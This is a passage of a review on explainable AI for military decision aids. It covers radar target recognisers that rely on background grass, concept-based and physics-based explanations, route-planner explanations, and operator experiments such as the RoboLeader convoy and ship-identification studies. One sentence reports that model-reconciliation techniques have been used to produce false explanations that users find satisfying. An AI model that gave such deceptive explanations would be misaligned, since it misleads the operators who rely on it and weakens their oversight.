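Four of the eight networks relied more on the background than on the vehicle. ConvNeXtTiny, the most accurate network, relied on the background most.

In MSTAR, the background contains information about the type of vehicle, which it should not. The vehicles stood on flat grassland whose brightness and texture varied with the type of vehicle, and the test images showed scenes similar to those in the training images, with the radar angle differing by only 2 degrees. A network can therefore pass the test partly by recognising the grass. When Li and colleagues randomised the brightness of the background relative to the vehicle, the background contributed less to the networks' answers, but the larger networks continued to use its texture.

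This is the best evidence that these methods are useful, although it shows them helping an engineer rather than an operator. The 98% accuracy did not reveal the fault, but a breakdown of three regions did, before anyone had to rely on the software in a different landscape.

*PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a project involving the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a recogniser that might let an operator use the same clue to catch individual mistakes. It treats a radar image as a graph in which each pixel is linked to its eight neighbours. Its network repeatedly combines each pixel's value with those of its neighbours. The software traces the most influential points back to the original image and colours them red. The display also lists the most likely classes with their probabilities.

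The recogniser was 99.2% accurate on MSTAR. Wijeratne and colleagues found that its correct answers rested mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while its errors often rested on the background. In one error, it labelled a BTR-70 troop carrier as a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, relying partly on pixels scattered across the ground. It gave the wrong class a probability of 46% and the right one 39%, so the probabilities also gave reason to doubt the answer.

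They advise decision-makers to allow for the influence of the background when the software has misclassified something. But a commander does not know when that has happened, so the red pixels would have to serve as the warning. Suppose the recogniser makes 8 errors in 1,000 images, and the maps for all 8 errors and 5% of the correct answers have red pixels in the background. The operator would then see about 58 maps with this warning, of which 8, or 14%, would be for errors.

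That would still be a good reason to look again, since the overall error rate is only 0.8%. But the 5% is an assumption. Li and colleagues' results suggest the true figure could be much higher, because their networks relied heavily on the background even though most of their answers were correct.

### Explaining in terms of concepts

According to Stramandinoli and colleagues, people who know the subject but not the software usually prefer explanations in familiar terms. "It has tracks" is easier to check than a red patch on the image. The method TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a concept such as tracks influences a trained network's output.

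A person first collects images that show the concept, such as tracks, and random images for comparison. The software records the network's internal values for each image and fits a straight boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary, v, points towards "more like tracks". For an image x of a tank, the software then calculates

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

which is how fast the tank score, h, rises as the image's internal values, a(x), move in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of tank images for which S(x) is positive. If that is true of 90 images in 100, the score is 0.9.

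This explains how the network treats tanks in general, so an operator cannot use it to learn whether tracks mattered in the image on the screen. It also tests only the concepts someone thought of, and few people would have thought to collect examples of "grass of a certain brightness" for MSTAR. A later method, ACE, finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping those that produce similar values inside the network, but the groups may mean nothing to a person.

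People also have to label the examples, which is much harder with radar images than with photographs. Most people could outline a turret in a clear photograph within seconds. In a SAR image, the turret may be a few bright dots that merge with those from the hull, because each pixel records how strongly something reflected the radar, not its colour or outline. The same vehicle can look very different when it turns, or when the radar uses another frequency or viewing angle. Interference between echoes covers the image in a grainy pattern called speckle, and the tops of tall objects can appear shifted towards the radar.

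Mandeep and colleagues note that image analysts need years of training to use such images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* that there are few public SAR benchmarks because annotation is difficult and experts must verify it. Even the outline of a vehicle can be uncertain. Li and colleagues used outlines that other researchers had calculated from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, and some of the outlines did not fully match the images.

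The same difficulty limits saliency maps. The periscope officer could recognise a harpoon once the heatmap had highlighted it, but a heatmap over a cluster of bright radar dots may direct an untrained operator to the right place without helping them understand what the dots show.

### Recognisers built to be readable

Developers can design a network to produce readable steps on the way to its answer, instead of trying to explain a finished network. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates a list of named concepts from the image, c = g(x), and another part predicts the label from that list alone, y = f(c). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to identify birds and to grade X-rays from ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, and its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept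 Bottleneck Models* (2021) applied the design to radio signals.

A vehicle recogniser of this kind might estimate 0.9 for tracks, 0.8 for a turret and 0.1 for a cargo bed. If the weights for "tank" were 2, 3 and −4, the score would be 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 3.8. An operator who could see there was no turret could set that estimate to zero, and the score would fall to 1.4. An operator cannot correct the software this way with a saliency map.

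The design works only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A network can also encode unrelated information in its concept estimates. For example, the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 for "turret" might depend on the background.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) used photographs of birds to test whether concept bottleneck models rely on information that their concepts do not express. When a model could use only its concepts, each computed from a local patch of the image, its accuracy was about 37%. A bottleneck model that scores much higher may therefore be using such information.

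Radar engineers can also build the explanation from physics. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes methods that represent a target as a set of scattering centres, the points and edges that return most of the radar energy. Each centre has measurable properties, such as its type and how its echo varies with angle.

*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) presents a method that converts a deep network's features into scattering components. The prediction is a weighted sum, Σ rᵢλᵢ, where rᵢ is a component and λᵢ is its weight, so a reader can see how much each component contributed to the answer. The method recognised targets accurately on four benchmark datasets.

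Physics also reduces the need for human labels. *PASTE* (2026) notes that fitting the full scattering model is impractical when software has to search a whole scene for targets, so it instead finds the strong reflections automatically and groups them into nine key points per target. These explanations suit a radar engineer better than an infantry officer, who would need someone to translate "a strong edge reflection at this angle" into "probably the side of the hull".

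### Recognisers that describe their evidence in words

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, might provide that translation. *SARVLM* (2025) reports strong results in captioning radar images. *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025) prompts a model in stages that imitate how an expert reads an image, for example by using the image's resolution to judge the size of objects.

A target recogniser can describe a vehicle correctly without having used that description to identify it. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and about 98% of its captions were right. An operator might take "tracked" as evidence for "T-72", but the model produced the name first, and the rest of the caption followed from it. Wrong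 captions almost always matched another vehicle's standard caption word for word. When the researchers asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, the model usually just repeated a caption.

In a separate test where the models only had to name the vehicle, one version invented types such as "D-72". The models also tended to confuse the BMP-2 with the BTR-70, the only two vehicles whose images the researchers converted with a different program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned the program's compression pattern. Neither a caption nor a map of patches would reveal this, because compression affects the whole image. The researchers suggest that future models generate the description before the name, so that the description can at least influence the name.

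The training material for explanations may also be weak. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) pairs radar images with chains of reasoning generated by a GPT model. A recogniser trained on these pairs learns to reproduce the GPT model's account of an image, which may differ from what an experienced analyst would notice.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 115 models relevant to radar images and warn that a model can write fluently without understanding the physics. A model trained only on ordinary aerial photographs may mistake a radar shadow for one cast by the sun, or describe a strong echo in terms of colour. On radar tasks, language models specialised for synthetic aperture radar (SAR) did not significantly outperform those trained on a mixture of sensors. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the shortage of annotated radar data.

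Even a model that reads the evidence correctly can apply it to the wrong object. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella beside a woman with a red one. Asked about the boy's umbrella, a model may correctly read the woman's as red but count that towards the wrong answer. In a subset of the paper's 28,000-problem benchmark, the question changes so that a piece of evidence should support a different answer. On average, about 51% of the evidence's effect moved to the new answer with a standard way of combining evidence, compared with 65% with the paper's own design.

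If a tank is parked beside a truck, the software could misidentify them as a single vehicle and report "truck-mounted gun, long barrel visible". The operator then has to check both that there is a barrel and which vehicle it belongs to.

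## How can a route-planning agent explain its choice?

A grid-based route planner can list every cost it added up, but an explanation has to pick out the few reasons that decided the result. The most important reason is often the rate at which the planner trades one kind of cost for another.

Suppose route A takes 40 minutes with a 6% risk of losing the vehicle, and route B takes 55 minutes with a 2% risk. To compare them, the planner needs a common unit, so its designer counts each percentage point of risk as w minutes. The lower score wins:

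A = 40 + 6w

B = 55 + 2w

The scores are equal when w = 3.75. The planner recommends A below that value and B above it. When w = 3, A scores 58 and B scores 61. When w = 5, A scores 70 and B scores 65.

If the agent only recommends route B, the commander can't see w, even though w expresses a military judgement. At 3.75 minutes per point, the certain loss of a vehicle counts the same as a delay of 375 minutes, or just over six hours. A commander might accept that rate for an empty supply drone but not for a vehicle with a crew. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people and planning software, given the same problem, generally settled on between two and six types of route. Each could be reasonable, depending on how someone weighted the criteria.

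### Comparing the route with its rivals

A contrastive explanation explains why one option was chosen over another. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that generates such explanations for planners that balance several objectives. The software looks for an alternative that beats the recommended plan on one objective, such as time, and does as well as possible on the others. It then puts the gains and losses into a fixed template. With w = 5, the explanation for the two routes would read roughly: "I could arrive 15 minutes sooner by taking route A. However, this would raise the risk of loss by 4 points. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra risk."

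From this, the user can work out that the planner counts a point of risk as more than 3.75 minutes (15/4). If the display only printed "w = 5", few people could judge that number without seeing how it affects real routes.

The search for alternatives can also find routes that no value of w would select. Suppose route C takes 50 minutes with a 5% risk, for a score of 50 + 5w. It beats A only if w is above 10, and B only if w is below about 1.7, so no value of w selects it. But if the vehicle must arrive within 50 minutes, C is the safest route that meets the limit. The method that Sukkerd and colleagues use can find C because it looks for the best plan within a time limit, instead of only adding up weighted time and risk.

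Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 online participants, who judged whether a delivery robot's path through a building matched a given set of priorities. Those who saw the explanations judged more accurately. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work, but the task was civilian.

Some planners rank their rules instead of setting an exchange rate between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each rule a limit and counts only the amount by which a path exceeds it. Route A exceeds a 3% limit on the risk of loss by 3 percentage points and route B stays within it, so a planner that ranks this limit above "arrive quickly" chooses B, however slow it is.

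The paper proves that, under certain conditions on how designers measure risk, if another path does better than the chosen one on one rule, the chosen path does better on some rule that does not rank below the first. An explanation could name that rule as the justification. It would also have to state the limit, which now reflects the judgement that w reflected before. With a limit of 6%, both routes would comply and the planner would choose A.

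### Tracing rules and search steps

The oldest way to explain a decision is to list the steps that led to it. Developers of expert systems did this by showing which rules the program had applied. Researchers then used simulations to safely try similar ideas with agents that act over time. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of these agents, including some that imitate pilots in training exercises, where explanations help to diagnose the agents' decisions.

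Another simulated agent, ARTUE, compares its observations with what its plan predicted. When the two differ, it generates an explanation, such as the presence of a previously unknown object, and uses it to choose a new goal. The explanation is part of the planning, but a supervisor could also read it to find out why the agent changed its goal.

A route planner can record every cell it examined and the cost it calculated for each. This record is complete and faithful, but on a large map it may have many thousands of entries. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) conclude in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that explanations of the search suit the algorithm's designers, and that explanations of the problem it solved serve users better.

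A route-planning agent can explain an action by tracing how it leads to the goal. If a user asks why the vehicle stops at a depot, the software can answer that the vehicle refuels there so that it can cross the valley to the objective on the other side. This justifies the stop, but it doesn't show that the plan is better than one that avoids the valley.

People usually want an explanation that compares the chosen plan with an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. "Why" questions accounted for 157 of them, and the other 11 asked "how" or "what". The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a particular action. The participants already understood the settings well. In an automated drilling project that Krarup and colleagues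 describe, users at first asked mainly how the system represented the problem, then asked about particular decisions once they trusted it.

### Asking for a different plan

Krarup and colleagues answer "why not?" questions by making the planner try the user's suggestion. The process has four stages:

1. The user asks a question, such as "Why doesn't the route use the bridge?"
2. The software turns it into a constraint: the route must use the bridge.
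3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem.
4. The same planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans.

In one warehouse example, a user asks why a worker called Tom sets up a shelf well before the delivery it is for. To answer, the planner delays the job by at least eight minutes. In the revised plan, Tom blocks a colleague's way to the shelf, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late. The user learns the reason for the early start from the consequences of delaying it, without having to follow the planner's search.

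The method depends on fast replanning. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions at random for 12 test problems and usually gave the planner three minutes for each. The median increase in planning time was under four seconds on every problem, but the planner found no answer in time for 86 of the questions. In those cases, the user cannot tell whether the suggestion is impossible or the planner needed more time.

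Some questions led to better plans than the original, and in one logistics problem the best of these took about a third less time. Many planners stop at a good plan because finding the best one would take too long, so an added constraint can lead the search to a better one. An officer who challenges a route may therefore be right even if the planner's map and costs are correct, and an interface that only justified the first plan would waste the officer's suggestion.

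Krarup and colleagues also tried the system on 20 volunteers. The ten who saw the differences highlighted and the costs compared were more satisfied than the ten who saw only the two plans. Some of the first group still wanted the software to state the reason for each choice instead of leaving them to infer it.

### Finding where the assumptions differ

Replanning doesn't help much if the user and the planner have different maps. Suppose a commander's map shows a 30-minute route over a bridge and a 45-minute route through a tunnel, so the planner's 55-minute route looks like a mistake. The planner has newer data showing rubble on the bridge, in the tunnel and on three streets that none of these routes uses.

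Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation that ignores such differences a "soliloquy", because it justifies the plan only by the system's own assumptions. They propose model reconciliation, in which the software looks for changes to the user's assumptions that would make its plan the best one for the user too. If M is the user's model of the problem, E the set of corrections and π the planner's plan, the condition is

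cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

In the example, correcting both the bridge and the tunnel satisfies the condition. Correcting only the bridge is not enough, because the commander would then expect the tunnel route. The other three corrections are true but irrelevant to this choice.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) compare several ways of choosing the corrections. A full list includes all five blockages, while a minimal explanation includes only the bridge and the tunnel. A third kind corrects only facts about actions in the plan, so it might confirm that the 55-minute road is open but leave out why the shorter routes are not.

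A minimal explanation saves time and bandwidth, but a later correction can make the earlier plan look wrong again. For example, the software might report a newly opened street without mentioning that rubble blocks its far end. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a longer type of explanation that remains valid whatever the software explains afterwards. The commander may also need the facts that a minimal explanation omits for another purpose, such as sending an ambulance down one of the three blocked streets.

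The 2018 study tested these explanations in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Twenty-seven participants played an outside commander with an outdated map and judged whether a robot's path was the best available. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. In a separate test, 22 people had to explain paths to a teammate. They mostly listed every difference between the maps, but most gave minimal explanations when the researchers asked them to be brief.

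A planner can also avoid having to explain by choosing the route the user expects, but that route can have a much higher path cost. In the 2018 study, the robot's best paths had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to explain, while paths that matched the commander's map had an average cost of 16 and needed no corrections. The averages come from different mixes of maps, so the ratio between the costs is only a rough guide.

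The original method assumed that the software had an accurate model of the user's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues survey later versions that work with several possible sets of beliefs or estimate the user's beliefs from the alternative the user suggests. They also note that researchers have used the same technique to produce false explanations that users find satisfying. A military system should therefore draw its corrections only from the data the planner used.

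The difference may also come from an error in the planner's map. If engineers cleared the bridge this morning and the commander knows it, the software should update its map instead of correcting the commander's. Even if the commander and the planner agree on every road and every risk, they may still differ on w, and correcting facts can't settle that difference.

### When there is no explicit plan

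All these methods need a planner that keeps its map, costs and goal separate from the search that uses them. A user can change one of these, run the search again and see what difference it makes.

Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of agent, which learns by trying actions, usually in a simulation, and receiving rewards for good results. Training produces a policy, π(s) = a, which assigns an action a to each situation s. The agent may choose one turn at a time without calculating a whole route, in which case it has no rejected route to show beside the chosen one. Its network's weights combine what it has learned about the terrain with what the rewards encouraged, so there is no separate value of w to display. Explicit planners are therefore easier to explain, except where an input, such as a radar on the map, came from a neural recogniser.

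Designers can recover part of the trade-off from a learned agent through reward decomposition. Instead of learning one total for each action, the agent learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward. If the designers had used w = 5 in training, an agent that had learned the two routes perfectly would predict these values where they divide:

| Turn | Time | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | −40 | −30 | −70 |
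| Towards B | −55 | −10 | −65 |

If designers separate the rewards for risk and time before training, the display could show that lower risk outweighed the extra time. But these numbers are the network's predictions. A planner's sums are at least correct for the map it has, whereas a badly trained agent may predict the wrong time even for a route it was trained on.

Other methods summarise the whole policy. Chakraborti and colleagues describe software that answers questions such as "when does the vehicle leave the road?" in terms the user has chosen, for example "when a radar is near and there is tree cover". Some methods pick out intermediate goals, and others reduce the network to a small diagram of states and the transitions between them. Developers can also use saliency maps, as they do for target recognisers.

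A summary is most useful before a mission, when an officer has to decide whether to use the agent. During the mission it can mislead, because a rule that describes 95% of the agent's choices may not fit the choice on the screen. Few researchers had tested such summaries on people by 2020. The survey lists user studies for two of the ten works it classes as explanations based on plans or policies.

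### Putting the reasons on a screen

In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) define three levels of information that an agent can show its operator. They adapted the levels from a theory of how people perceive, understand and predict events. The report includes uncertainty in level 3, but researchers often treat it as a separate element, U. The table applies the scheme to route B, with invented details.

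| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its plan | A line on the map along route B |
| 2 | Its reasoning | A radar covers part of route A; one point of risk counts as 5 minutes |
| 3 | Its predicted outcomes | Arrival in 55 minutes, 2% risk of loss |
| U | The uncertainty of those predictions | Arrival in 50 to 65 minutes; the radar report is six hours old |

Chen and colleagues do not think operators always need every level. An operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its predicted outcome. For the two routes, that is enough only if the display shows both predicted outcomes, so that the operator can weigh 15 minutes against 4 points without knowing w. Chen and colleagues also expect more information to add to the operator's workload. They do not expect transparency always to increase trust, which should fall if transparency reveals that an agent is unreliable.

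A small error in the estimated risk can change which route the planner chooses. If the true risk on route A is 5% instead of 6%, the value of w at which the routes tie rises from 3.75 to 5, so a planner with w = 4 would switch from B to A. A difference of one percentage point may be well within the error of any wartime estimate.

Maps are well suited to level 1. Perelman and colleagues, also at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on an interface for robotic combat vehicles that had drawn only a simple line from the vehicle to its destination. Their Transparent Route Planner draws the path the vehicle will take. The route calculation accounts for obstacles, electronic threats such as jammers, and physical threats such as roadside bombs.

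Their second tool, the Comparator Display, plots each route's score for fuel use, signal quality and avoidance of possible bombs. For a cost x, such as time or risk, the score is

f(x) = (2 − x/min) + |lowest value of (2 − x/min)|

where min is the lowest cost among the routes. On risk, route B would score 2 and route A would score 0. The scores would be exactly the same if the risks were 0.02% and 0.06%, because the formula uses only the ratio between them. An operator could therefore give up 15 minutes to avoid a negligible danger. Printing the actual risks beside the points would prevent this.

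Perelman and colleagues tested the two tools separately on ten civilian employees of the laboratory. With the tools, participants were better at predicting the vehicle's path and at identifying which threats it was avoiding. The tested version of the Comparator Display showed only one route at a time, so the experiment did not test its main purpose, comparing routes.

Text suits reasons that have no position on the map, such as those given in the template from Sukkerd and colleagues. A slider suits the weight w because it would let operators see and change it, as Perelman and colleagues recommend for the weight of each factor. If an operator dragged w down from 5, the recommendation would switch from B to A at 3.75, which would show how close the decision had been. But an operator could also keep adjusting w until the system recommended the route they already preferred, so the system should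 record the final setting for whoever reviews the decision.

Army researchers have used the transparency levels to design displays for IMPACT, the multi-vehicle planner described earlier, and for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that accompanies infantry. According to *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, people used both in simulation experiments.

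### A drone swarm with readable rules

*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework from the German Aerospace Center for planning drone swarm missions. The framework is meant to combine learning with reasons that people can read. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a battery at 70% may be "sufficient" to one degree and "limited" to another.

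Experts write the rules, such as "if the risk level is high and the task priority is low, postpone the task". The software converts each measurement into degrees of truth, applies every relevant rule and combines the results into one recommendation. If the risk is "high" to degree 0.8 and the priority is "low" to degree 0.6, a common version of fuzzy logic applies the rule with the lower strength, 0.6. The explanation shown to the operator comes from the same rules as the recommendation, so it should be faithful.

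Reinforcement learning then adjusts the boundaries of terms such as "high" and the weight of each rule, within set limits, but it cannot rewrite the rules. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning could still make the system less intuitive. If training lowered the boundary so that a 3% risk counted as "high", the explanation would describe a much smaller risk in the same words. The display would need to give the number as well as the word.

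Özcan and colleagues proposed the framework but had not tested it with users. They planned to evaluate it in simulated missions, such as search and rescue after a disaster, with drone operators of varying experience. They found only eight publications since 2018 that specifically examined explainable decision-making for drone swarms.

A related project at the same centre has shown its work to military users, though only as a mock-up. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for a fighter pilot who commands several drones. When a measure such as risk leaves its acceptable range, the planning system proposes new missions. The pilot sees a map, a summary of each plan as icons and three progress bars, and a panel that opens to show more detail.

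German Air Force pilots reviewed the mock-up in a workshop. They liked the icons and bars but thought the mock-up gave too much detail about risk. They wanted more information on the map and a map-based picture of who would do what instead of a text schedule. They also wanted an efficient way to give the planner new constraints, such as a no-fly zone or an order to keep half the drones within a certain distance of the aircraft. They preferred to adjust a plan by changing the accepted level of risk or putting tasks ahead of timing, rather than by redrawing the details.

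## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

The German pilots' comments show which display they would like to use, but not whether it would improve their decisions. To test that, researchers have an agent make some wrong recommendations and count how often people catch them. They also need to count how often people reject good advice, because the overall acceptance rate combines good and bad recommendations. If an agent is right 70% of the time and people accept 90% of its recommendations, they accept at least 20 wrong recommendations out of every 100 it makes.

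*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on explaining warnings of cyberattacks on drones, used a strict form of this test. The researchers recorded each operator's decision before and after they saw the explanation, so they could measure separately how often operators corrected a wrong judgement by following good advice and how often they kept a right judgement despite bad advice. A display can improve one of these rates and worsen the other.

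The main military experiments compare final decisions. A useful benchmark is the score someone would get by accepting every recommendation without checking it. If people given an explanation score no higher than that, they would do at least as well without checking.

### Reasons that helped people reject bad advice

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two convoy experiments from the US Army Research Laboratory. Each had 60 participants with an average age of 21, recruited through a Florida university. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 detours, six of which were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each detour while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from headquarters.

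In the first experiment, icons on the map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and headquarters sent messages saying whether a danger was real or had passed. Participants knew nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe as the planned route. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another group also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report it was based on. The table gives the averages for this experiment and for the second, which gave participants more information.

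| What the agent showed | Bad detours accepted, of 6 (first experiment) | Correct decisions, of 18 (first experiment) | Bad detours accepted, of 6 (second experiment) | Correct decisions, of 18 (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 13.3 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 14.7 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

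In the first experiment, people who saw a reason accepted about 65% fewer bad detours than those who saw only the recommendation. The difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Both groups took about 7.5 seconds on average to decide. Eight people accepted all six bad detours, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

Participants in every group had enough information to route the convoy without the agent, so the reason probably helped by showing them which fact to check. If RoboLeader gave a bomb as its reason for a detour and headquarters had reported that the danger had passed, participants could easily see the contradiction. Participants who saw only the recommendation had to remember the relevant message from a stream that included orders for other units.

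The gain in correct decisions was smaller, from 14.1 to 15.7, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Someone who accepted every detour would score 12, so even the group without reasons was checking the advice to some extent.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that this detail was ambiguous, since the message gave the age in hours but not what it implied about the advice. They also suggest that too much information overwhelmed people, but their measurements give that explanation little support. Overall workload did not rise significantly, and people who saw the age of the report felt less frustrated and less rushed than those who saw only the reason.

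Designers who follow the transparency levels would show uncertainties such as the age of a report. The convoy result suggests that they should also explain what that age means, for example that headquarters has since sent a newer report about the same place.

### When the operator already has the facts

In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave 60 new participants a map that also marked dangers on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were longer, listing the dangers on both routes and the weight it had given each. This time the reasons did not significantly change how many bad detours people accepted.

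This is partly because people who saw only the recommendation accepted just one bad detour on average, so adding reasons could not have lowered that average by more than one. The published averages and standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding a reason, from about 0.8 fewer bad detours accepted to about 0.6 more. This rules out an effect as large as in the first experiment, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

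The extra map information may have done more than the agent's reasons to stop people from accepting bad detours. People who received recommendations without reasons accepted an average of 3.25 bad detours in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second, which added the map information. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, but both used the same simulator, training and recruitment pool. An army that can make only one improvement might therefore do better to show the dangers on both routes than to have the agent explain its recommendations.

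But people did not make more correct decisions overall. The averages imply that those who saw only the recommendation rejected about 3.8 of the 12 good detours in the second experiment (18 decisions − 13.2 correct − 1.0 bad detours accepted), compared with 0.85 in the first. With dangers marked on both routes, they were more critical of all the advice, good and bad. They averaged 13.2 correct decisions, only slightly more than the 12 they would have got right by accepting every detour.

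Showing RoboLeader's weights did not solve this problem. Participants may have disagreed with the weights or lacked a good way to use them. Either way, an experiment that counted only how often participants accepted bad detours would have made the second map look like a clear success.

### Choosing between two plans

The IMPACT programme, which developed the multi-vehicle planner described earlier, tested explanations in a different kind of decision. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an agent offered two plans for each mission and marked one as its first choice. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

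The lowest transparency level showed the plans without the agent's reasoning, so this study had an unexplained baseline. The next level added the reasoning, and the highest added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Performance and trust increased with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

In *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, a master's thesis that reviews these experiments, Chan (2017) points out that participants had to choose one of the two plans even if they disagreed with both. The result is therefore limited evidence about advice that recommends a single route. Participants could always compare the agent's first choice with the other plan, and they knew the other plan was right whenever the first choice was wrong, whereas an operator who sees only one route has to think of the alternative.

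*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) also included a baseline without explanations. Participants defended a base with a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The baseline display showed only a map with the vehicles and an agent's proposed routes. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third added the uncertainties in its plans. Participants performed better with the more transparent displays, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. Participants did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond.

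The programme's researchers also described two experiments in a paper for NATO. In one, 53 students worked with an agent that was right in five of eight missions. Every display included the agent's reasoning, so the experiment tested the effect of adding predictions and uncertainty, with no unexplained advice for comparison. Students made more correct choices when they saw the predictions and uncertainty. They took some seconds longer, but their workload did not increase. The other experiment, with 29 students, found no difference in performance. That result weakens the case for the extra information but does not refute it, because a sample that small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

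According to Chan's summary of IMPACT work published in 2017, people found the agent most usable when it showed its reasoning and predictions. When it also showed uncertainty, they found it less usable but made more correct decisions. A designer who chose the display based on users' preferences might therefore remove information that helps them decide correctly.

### Identifying ships at sea

In Chan's own target-identification experiment, 27 staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group had to decide whether ships were friendly, neutral or suspect. A simulated agent recommended an answer using data from a drone's camera, radar and electronic-emissions sensor. Its recommendations were wrong for 30% of the ships because it lacked radar data from the participant's own ship and the identification signals that ship received from other vessels. Participants could see both elsewhere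 on the screen.

Each participant used three displays, in an order that varied between participants, and was scored on identifying 20 ships with each. Even the simplest display gave more than a recommendation. It also marked the ship's appearance, movement and electronic emissions in green, yellow or red to show whether each suggested a threat. The second display added written reasons, and the third added both written reasons and predictions.

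| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice replaced with the right answer | All ships identified correctly | Average time to correct wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and colour codes | 84% | 83% | 84% | 26 seconds |
| With reasons | 94% | 76% | 88% | 33 seconds |
| With reasons and predictions | 98% | 81% | 93% | 33 seconds |

The overall percentages can be calculated from Chan's figures because 14 of every 20 recommendations were right. There was a real improvement, from 84% to 93%, but all of it came from people accepting more of the right advice. Explanations did not help them correct the wrong advice, though the dip to 76% could easily be chance because each person saw only six wrong recommendations per display.

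Explanations like these could help where the main problem is that crews ignore a good recogniser, as in underwater mine hunting. But the experiment provides no evidence that they make a crew less likely to fire at a ship the recogniser has wrongly called suspect.

Chan used signal detection measures to separate two changes in behaviour. Participants became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, with their sensitivity (d′) rising from 1.99 to 2.66 between the simplest display and the fullest. They also became more inclined to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Both changes made them more likely to accept the agent's correct recommendations, but the greater inclination to accept worked against their improved sensitivity when the agent was wrong.

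Chan also describes a 2014 study by Helldin that comes closer to testing an unexplained target label. It compared no aid, an aid that proposed a classification, and an aid that also gave its reasoning. The reasoning improved performance but increased decision time and workload. The fullest display contained much more information than the others, and participants thought more training would help them use it faster. Training might therefore reduce the added time and workload, but the study did not test that.

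### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the largest military research effort on this question, its explainable AI programme, from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce machine-learning systems that people could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, while keeping the systems' performance high.

DARPA set two kinds of test problem that closely match the two kinds of decision aid discussed here. In the data-analytics problem, software picked out items of interest in images, video and other data, and an analyst had to decide which to accept. In the autonomy problem, a person had to understand the decisions of a simulated autonomous system, such as a drone, well enough to know when to rely on it.

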